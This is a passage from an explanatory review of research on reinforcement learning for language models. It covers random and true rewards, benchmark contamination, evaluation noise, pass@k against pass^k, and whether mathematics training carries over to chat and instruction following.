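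Several of the search experiments described earlier used chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Two search methods that use the same model have access to any memorised answers it contains, so contamination probably distorts a comparison between them less than it distorts a claim about the model's reasoning.

To test how rewards affect a model that cannot rely on memorised answers, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a dataset of randomly generated arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps, 700 of each, and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse.

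This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500, because more than the novelty of the problems changed. The task was different, and so was the reward. Many answers are long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, which a model almost never matches exactly, so a right-or-wrong reward would nearly always be zero. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for an answer $a$ when the true value is $b$:

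$$r = 1 - \tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac12\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

The last denominator includes a tiny constant. In the example, an answer of 8585.9 scores about 0.95 and an answer of 8500 about 0.495. To vary only contamination, an experiment would keep the MATH format and the 0-or-1 reward but use newly written competition problems.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised scores on the 2024 AIME exam by 10.2 points, and true rewards raised them by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which is newer than all the models they tested, rewards other than the true one changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards had a clear advantage.

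Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, since a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved with them. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. But they also say that this model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not gain as much. Their results show that contamination isn't enough to produce the gains, but leave open whether the gains can occur without it. *Mirage or Method?* gives a broader condition, that the model already does well on the task, as measured by pass@k. A model could meet this condition either by having memorised the problems or by being able to solve them.

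The most direct evidence that memory contributes to higher scores comes from experiments on a model's internal layers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, an ICML 2026 paper, traces the retrieval of memorised answers to middle layers (18 to 20) and later layers that adapt to the result. When the researchers weakened this pathway, the suspicious gains on familiar questions shrank, while performance on new ones hardly changed. Unlike a correlation between leaked problems and higher scores, an intervention like this can show cause.

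### Low baselines and lucky runs

Training gains are measured from a model's score before training, which depends heavily on the prompt. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the score considerably. Measured from 64.4%, the gain from random rewards would be 6.4 points and the gain from true rewards would be 14.1 points.

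Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those in official releases or standardised evaluations. Most of the papers' starting scores were much lower. In quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model under a proper evaluation. The likely causes are an unsuitable prompt, the wrong sampling temperature, too few tokens allowed, or a program that couldn't find the answer in the response. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the way a program extracts answers can by itself change a MATH score by up to 10 points.

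Wu and colleagues found that the base versions of Qwen2.5 had not learned the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, and scored much lower with it than without it. Much of the apparent gain from training came from learning the template.

However, comparing published scores can't show how much to subtract from a gain. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, subtracts about 15 points from every result, which leaves about 5 for random rewards and 15 for true ones. This assumes that a better evaluation would raise the score before training but not the score afterwards. If it raised both equally, the gain would not change. Finding out requires testing the model before and after training under the same good settings, which Chandak and colleagues did not do.

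Luck can't explain a gain of 21 points on 500 problems, where the 95% margin for the difference between two independent scores is about 6 points. A single AIME year is another matter. If a model has an average success rate $p$ on $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 30 problems and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 9.1 points, so the 95% margin is about 18 points either way. Two models tested independently would have to differ by about 25 points, or eight problems, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The 4.5 points in the 2025 results above are little more than one problem.

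A model's benchmark score can vary widely between runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tested models repeatedly on AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored between 30% and 70%, and OpenAI's o3-mini between 70% and 100%. A single run of each could have shown a tie at 70% or a 70-point lead for o3-mini.

Many papers now average over repeated runs, which removes only part of the uncertainty. If $p_i$ is the model's success rate on problem $i$, the squared standard error splits in two:

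$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(p_i)}{n}$$

Random error in a benchmark score comes partly from the model's random sampling and partly from the choice of problems. Suppose a model takes a 30-problem test and solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The standard error from sampling is 5.5 points for a single run and 1.0 point for the average of 32 runs. The standard error from the choice of problems stays at 7.3 points however many times the test is repeated. Comparing two models problem by problem cancels much of this second error, as long as the same problems are hard for both.

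Neither remedy accounts for variation between training runs. Two runs with the same settings and different seeds can produce different models, and testing one model a thousand times doesn't show how the other performs. The conflicting results on clipping show how misleading a single run can be. Chen and colleagues summarise their gains as averages over six runs.

### New abilities or more frequent old ones

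Suppose a gain survives all of these checks. The model may still have learned nothing new. In this invented example, a model gets two problems, and training helps with one and hurts with the other:

| | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The score on a single try almost triples, while the model loses a problem that it could have solved given enough attempts.

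In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using pass@k with k of up to 1,024. In model after model, the trained version did better with few samples, but the base model caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then went ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

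Such losses don't follow from the filter argument about RLVR, in which the best policy keeps all accepted responses in their original proportions. A perfect filter would also raise the success rate on the harder problem described above to nearly 100%. Yue and colleagues suspected that trained models' responses just varied too little, so they raised the sampling temperature until the trained model's responses were as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead.

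Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model, using perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability that a model gives each token of a response. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the most typical of the base model's own. They conclude that the base model already had the reasoning. A test on two AIME problems with 16 responses from each model is too small to support that conclusion. Low perplexity also means only that the base model typically gives each next token a high probability, which is little evidence of how often it would produce the whole line of argument.

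Pass@k also counts right answers that come from bad reasoning or luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had reported. With the stricter count, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 samples, and the lead was larger on the uncontaminated 2025 exam.

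Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers should favour sound reasoning. If $\alpha$ is the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, the answer key acts as a checker of reasoning that makes random errors, with a Youden's index $J$ of $\alpha-\beta$. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, even though only the answers are checked. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.2 and 30% of responses are sound, a sound response has an average advantage of about +1.00 and an unsound one −0.43. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails when one kind of bad reasoning reliably leads to right answers. The argument also doesn't show that the sound reasoning is new.

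The weak point of Wen and colleagues' experiment is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that assessed the reasoning in each response several times. They checked some of its verdicts by hand. Repeating the assessment corrects for random errors but not for a consistent bias. The judge was trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and it may be more likely to accept solutions in that style. Yue and colleagues had people read the reasoning instead. Of the seven hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, one was too unclear to count, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had at least one sound solution for four out of six. These samples are too small to contradict Wen and colleagues' findings.

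Code is a better test because a program that passes every test case is rarely a lucky guess, though weak test cases let some wrong programs through. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on three coding benchmarks, but Wen and colleagues cite a report that a trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

Their own results also vary by benchmark. The trained model's advantage was much less visible on MATH-500 and AMC, whose problems the base model could solve soundly within a few tries, and it had no advantage on Minerva. Both sides may therefore be right about the problems they studied. Training seems to make sound solutions more common on hard competition problems that resemble the training data, and to reduce coverage somewhat on other problems.

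Two further results suggest that training can take a model beyond what its base can do. On RandomCalculation, which can't be in any model's training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better on average than the best of 16 responses from its untrained version, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. Sixteen responses is a small number, since Yue and colleagues often saw the base model overtake the trained one only after a hundred or more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base.

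Scale may also matter. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *Tülu 3* and *Spurious Rewards*, argues in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects) that academic experiments use far less computing power than those at leading laboratories. He expects small runs to bring out what a model already knows and much larger ones to teach new behaviour. None of the experiments above is large enough to test this.

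### Right once and right every time

Even if training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, users benefit, because they usually ask once. But average accuracy on single tries doesn't show whether a model is dependable. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts. Its accuracy on one try is 83%, and any four of the six attempts include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. The chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct, written pass^4, is 5/15, or 33%.

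*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this measure. It has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. In one question, the model must count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, they succeeded on 86% of families on average, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

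If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8% and a pass^4 (correct on all four tries) of 97.5% on single questions, so it failed nearly the same few questions every time. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Resampling can help only with the questions a model sometimes gets right.

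Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the questions are harder for models than most easy questions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In the category that covers arithmetic, symbol manipulation and formatting constraints, GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all 16 tries for 98.3% of question families.

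In that category, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% at low reasoning effort and 97.5% at high effort. Over the whole benchmark, its chance of giving at least one correct answer per family was close to 100% at both settings. More reasoning therefore made the model more consistent without extending what it could do at its best, which is similar to what Yue and colleagues say about training.

### Controls for each doubt

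A researcher who wants to claim that a reward improved reasoning could run these controls:

- **Reward content:** Train the same model with random rewards, and repeat the comparison on at least one model from another family.
- **Contamination:** Test on problems written or generated after the model's training data ends, and check whether the model can complete truncated versions of the older ones.
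- **Baseline:** Search for good prompts and sampling settings for the untrained model as well as the trained one, and use the same answer checker for both.
- **Noise:** Train with several seeds, sample many responses per problem, and report the difference problem by problem with its margin of error.
- **New ability:** Plot pass@k for both models up to several hundred samples on problems whose answers are hard to guess, and have people read a sample of the reasoning.
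- **Consistency:** Report pass^k next to single-try accuracy, on reworded versions of each problem as well as the original.

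## What the results say about general use

A developer building a writing assistant could take a good result on MATH-500 to mean that the reward model will also pick good essays, that the trained model will write better ones, or that the search method will work with a reward for essays. Papers often conflate these claims, though each needs its own evidence. For example, RLVR can improve a model without a reward model, and a search method can be sound even if the reward model it uses scores essays inaccurately.

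### Reward models that recognise right answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models that identify correct answers also help to train chat models that people prefer. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, scores reward models on 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's vote. It also uses data from five benchmarks with checkable answers: MATH, IFEval, a set of short Python problems, and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

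For the checkable part, Frick and colleagues had four language models each generate 32 responses per prompt. They dropped most prompts on which a model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They then drew pairs of one right and one wrong response and counted how often a reward model ranked the right one higher.

To find out which scores predict success in training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained nine times with DPO, each time with a different reward model. The reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt was paired with a randomly chosen one for training. Users then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena.

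| Reward model | Accuracy on MATH pairs | Accuracy on IFEval pairs | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 79% | 62% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 71% | 57% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 73% | 64% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 68% | 62% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 71% | 58% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 70% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 63% | 54% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 70% | 62% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 65% | 63% | 1172 |

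Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement over the untrained model, which scored 1178. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The top and bottom of the table are 44 points apart, which on the site's scale means that the best model would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

Among the five checkable sets, mathematics was the best single predictor of the Arena score. In the table, accuracy on MATH pairs has a correlation of 0.75 with that score, while accuracy on IFEval has a correlation of only 0.16. The IFEval correlation may be low partly because all nine reward models scored between 54% and 64% on that set, where guessing gives 50%, so their accuracy varied little. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.75 is also wide, from about 0.17 to 0.94.

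Accuracy on the human votes predicted the outcome even better. Its correlation with the Arena score reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by the prompt categories on which it did worst. They suggest that a weakness in any category gives the model under training something to exploit. But nine reward models are too few to separate 0.80 from 0.75, and the human votes had the advantage of coming from the same site as the final test and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final scores for style, the human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the checkable sets predicted them as well as before.

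The measure most like best-of-N is how often the response a reward model scores highest out of 32 is correct. It predicted the Arena scores less well than accuracy on pairs did. Frick and colleagues think DPO could be the reason, because it learns from a fixed set of responses and so is less prone to over-optimisation. A training method that keeps generating new responses might depend more on how reliable a reward model's highest scores are.

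*RewardBench 2* describes using PPO and 17 reward models to train an early Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training, and the best run exceeded the 60.3 that DPO achieves with the same preference data. RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-16 accuracy well, but with PPO, reward models that scored anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to about the same performance. Very weak reward models gave worse results.

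Some top-scoring reward models that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a relative of the Tülu model but not its direct ancestor, did much worse than that. Reward models trained on a different set of prompts also did worse. PPO keeps changing the responses that a reward model scores, which could expose weaknesses that best-of-N does not. A shared ancestor may matter less with DPO, since InternLM2 7B, which is not from the Llama family, came third in the table above. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

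A reward model that judges mathematics well may not judge instruction following well. On *RewardBench 2*, several reward models picked the one correct response out of four about 70% of the time in mathematics, but only about 40% of the time when a response had to obey a precise instruction. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

### Training on mathematics and training on chat

Studies of how training carries over to other tasks usually change both the prompts and the reward at once. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without chat training, and used PPO with the same settings throughout. Each run used 5,000 prompts from one of three sources: competition problems from MATH, web questions with reference answers (mostly on science and engineering), and chat requests, such as one for affordable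 places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier that compared the final answer with the reference or an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored responses without a reference answer.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
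| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH-500, all six trained models scored within about two points of each other. With only 500 problems, chance alone could produce a larger gap. The model trained on chat requests did as well as the one trained on mathematics, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. But on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), the chat-trained model scored twice as high as the one trained on mathematics with a verifier.

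Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points when the training prompts were mathematics problems and by 12.7 points when they were web questions. Answers to broader questions can differ in clarity and helpfulness, whereas a competition problem leaves little to judge beyond correctness. More data didn't close the gap between the verifier and the reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which earlier work trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

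Yin and colleagues conclude that mathematical ability depends little on the prompts or the type of reward. This result may be partly specific to Qwen models, some of which have improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. The study includes no run with random rewards, so it cannot show how much of the 7.6-point gain from chat training came from the reward model's judgments. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, chat training raised the MATH-500 score from 43.6 to 47.2 and mathematics training raised it to 46.8, but neither gain is clearly larger than chance could produce.

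Better answer formatting and contamination are simpler but less convincing explanations for the Qwen gains. Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on MATH-500 and found that only 1.8% of the untrained model's responses had sound reasoning in the wrong format, so learning to format answers can account for little of the improvement. Contamination can't explain all of the gains, because chat training and mathematics training both raised single-try accuracy on AIME 2026, an exam newer than the model.

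The starting model matters even more for the rise in chat scores. Qwen3-4B-Base hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts before training, and on 3.2% after training on mathematics with a verifier. Some of its rise on AlpacaEval 2, from 4.3 to 29.9, therefore probably reflects learning to finish an answer. The Llama model had already been trained for chat, and the same mathematics training raised its score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

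The size of the advantage from chat training also depends on the judge. The scores in the table come from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same responses on AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model scored 21.9 and the mathematics-trained one 8.9, so the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. The chat-trained model scored higher with both judges, and it stayed well ahead on Arena-Hard with style control (77.0 to 62.8). The reward model and both judges may still favour the same feature of the responses, other than length or formatting.

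A developer who wants both mathematical reasoning and instruction following can train on both kinds of prompt. When half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, using a verifier to score the mathematics half gave 81.0 on MATH-500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 78.6 and 54.0 when the reward model scored everything. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave 83.2 on MATH-500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. The sequential runs had twice as much training, and repeating one mixed run with another random seed changed scores on these benchmarks by up to about two points, so small differences are weak evidence.

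A verifier and a reward model can also score the same response. In *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), the system ranks the $G$ responses to a prompt by correctness and uses a process reward model only to order responses that are equally correct. If response $i$ has rank $\rho_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

With four responses, the advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, and a wrong answer never receives a higher advantage than a right one, however well its steps score. This method averaged 42.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the best weighted sum of the two rewards. Pronesti and colleagues also trained a model on multiple-choice medical questions and report that the gains carried over to open-ended ones, which a single LLM judge graded against rubrics.

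### From mathematics to instructions and back

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how highly a judge rates an answer, and a model could improve on both while failing to follow word limits. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, included IFEval in their tests. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and once using supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

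| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods had similar effects on mathematics but very different ones elsewhere. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moved the model from its starting point. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after GRPO and 0.283 after a variant of imitation training. In one example, the imitation-trained model was asked to write a resignation email and filled its response with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical reasoning. GRPO trains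 on the model's own responses, so it is less likely to change how the model writes about other subjects.

The evidence that GRPO preserved the model's other skills is stronger than the evidence that it improved them. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain elsewhere}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

For four benchmarks that need little reasoning, the index after GRPO is +29.3. But 88% of that comes from CoQA, where the starting score was only 10.0, probably because the model failed to answer in the expected form. IFEval rose by 0.8 points, or about four of its 541 prompts.

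The index can also mislead because it divides by the gain in mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained two imitation models, one on solutions with long reasoning and one on shorter solutions. The model trained on shorter solutions had the higher average on the four benchmarks, 29.0 against 21.1. Its index was still six times worse, at −250.2 against −41.2, only because it had improved less in mathematics.

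In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that mathematics training can weaken instruction following. They added up to three checkable constraints, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese, to each of 420 mathematics problems. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

They also trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. In the general 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. With 420 problems, that fall is only just larger than chance would explain. The share also fell in the other three models, by less than two percentage points each. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate another model's solutions reduced this share more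 than GRPO did, to 7.9%, as in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

Longer reasoning seems to be part of the reason that instruction following gets worse as mathematical reasoning improves. Fu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with different limits on response length, and gave no reward to responses that ran over. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model met all constraints on 19.1% of problems and averaged 28.7% on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%. They suspect that a long chain of reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all constraints on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

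The loss isn't inevitable. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, derived a reward from a reasoning model's internal signals and reported better instruction following with no loss of reasoning. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) treats mathematics problems as a useful supplement when training a model to follow complex instructions.

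Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a Cohere model, on 56,339 prompts with checkable instructions and no mathematics problems. Checklist rewards raised its IFEval score by 11.1 points and its MATH-500 score from 87.6 to 90.2. When programs supplied the reward, IFEval rose by 15.0 points, but MATH-500 only reached 87.8. A judge that reads the whole response may encourage more careful work in general, but a gain of 2.6 points on 500 problems could also be chance. The results suggest that training on instructions did not harm the model's mathematics.

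### Why the studies disagree

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, the trained models gained 2.87% on the kinds of task in their training data and lost 3.19% on other kinds. Results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, improved by 5.1% on mathematics and 1.7% on other tasks, while a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.1% on code and lost 23.3% on other tasks.

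Because the published models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained one small reasoning model on three separate sets of 40,000 problems. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped reliably with questions about law, finance or medicine. Training on questions from such fields did help with mathematics and code. Yin and colleagues similarly found that chat training helped with mathematics far more than mathematics training helped with chat.

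The table sets the controlled experiments on mathematics training side by side. All of them used a reward for correct final answers.

| Study | Starting model | Change in mathematics | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500: 71.6 to 79.8 | AlpacaEval 2: 4.3 to 29.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | MATH-500: 43.6 to 46.8 | AlpacaEval 2: 20.8 to 23.3 |
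| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500: 60.4 to 87.8 | IFEval: 69.2 to 70.0 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Average: 13.6 to 28.4 | Constraints on mathematics problems: 16.0 to 10.5 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting model. A model without chat training may fail to end its responses or present its answers properly, and almost any reasonable reward can correct that. The correction also improves results on unrelated tasks, which looks like transfer of reasoning. A finished chat model already does both, so its results are a better guide for a developer who wants to improve an existing assistant. In the Llama experiment, mathematics training with a verifier did little to improve such a model's chat performance.

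Other differences come from what the reward measures. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives no credit for obeying a constraint or being pleasant to read, so training can make those qualities better or worse. Rewarding only constraints has the same weakness, as shown by the fall in AlpacaEval scores after constraint training. A reward model scores the whole response, including some aspects of correctness, which may be why training with it improved mathematics nearly as much as training with the verifier.

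The tests also measure instruction following on different kinds of prompts. IFEval attaches constraints to ordinary requests, on which mathematics training changed Huan and colleagues' model very little. Fu and colleagues attached constraints to mathematics problems, the kind of prompt on which training had changed the responses. Both results can hold for the same model, which might keep a recipe under 100 words but break a ban on commas halfway through a long calculation. For open-ended requests, the results also depend on the judge. The gap on AlpacaEval 2 was less than half as large with Gemini as the judge as it was with Qwen2.

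### Search methods where nothing can be checked

There is little direct evidence that a search method that works on mathematics will also work on essays. Most comparisons of search methods use only mathematics, and the studies that cover both kinds of task usually vary something other than the search method. For example, the best-of-16 experiment in *RewardBench 2* covered both but compared reward models under a single search method, so it shows which reward models carry over between tasks but not whether search methods do.

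One comparison suggests that the ranking of methods can change between tasks. TPO, which revises drafts, beat best-of-N on chat prompts but only matched it on MATH-500, in separate studies with different models. TPO may suit chat better, or the judge may have scored its answers higher because they were longer. Written proofs are a little closer to essays, and human experts have marked proofs selected by automatic graders. But proofs are still mathematics, and experts largely agree on what makes one correct.

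Majority voting can't be used on essays, and even methods that can run on any task may rank differently when quality is a matter of degree. Suppose one method always returns a response worth 7 out of 10, while another returns a 10 on 70% of attempts and a 4 on the rest. If 6 is a pass, the first method passes every time and the second only 70% of the time. But the second has the higher average, 8.2 against 7, so a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong would rank the two methods in the wrong order for users who care about average quality.

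A proper test of whether results on mathematics carry over to open-ended requests would run several search methods on both, with the same base model, reward model and amount of compute. If the mathematics runs used a specialised process reward model and the open-ended runs used a general one, a difference in results might come from the reward models rather than the tasks. The test would also need to vary the number of samples, because over-optimisation can begin at a different point on each kind of task.

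The true reward for the open-ended requests should come from people who do not know which method produced each response. A cheaper version could use an LLM judge that is unrelated to the reward model, and check a sample of its judgements against human ones. Two controls would show whether the reward contributes anything. The first is to return one of the samples at random. This is the search equivalent of a training run on open-ended requests in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), in which each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The second is to return the longest sample, as Singhal and colleagues did.

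If one method beats another 55% of the time, about 800 votes give an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. Five methods form ten pairs, so a full comparison would need about 8,000 votes, fewer than Frick and colleagues collected in six days. Testing only two or three methods would need fewer votes but prove little. If the results on mathematics and essays were unrelated, the chance of the methods finishing in the same order on both would be one in six with three methods and one in 120 with five.
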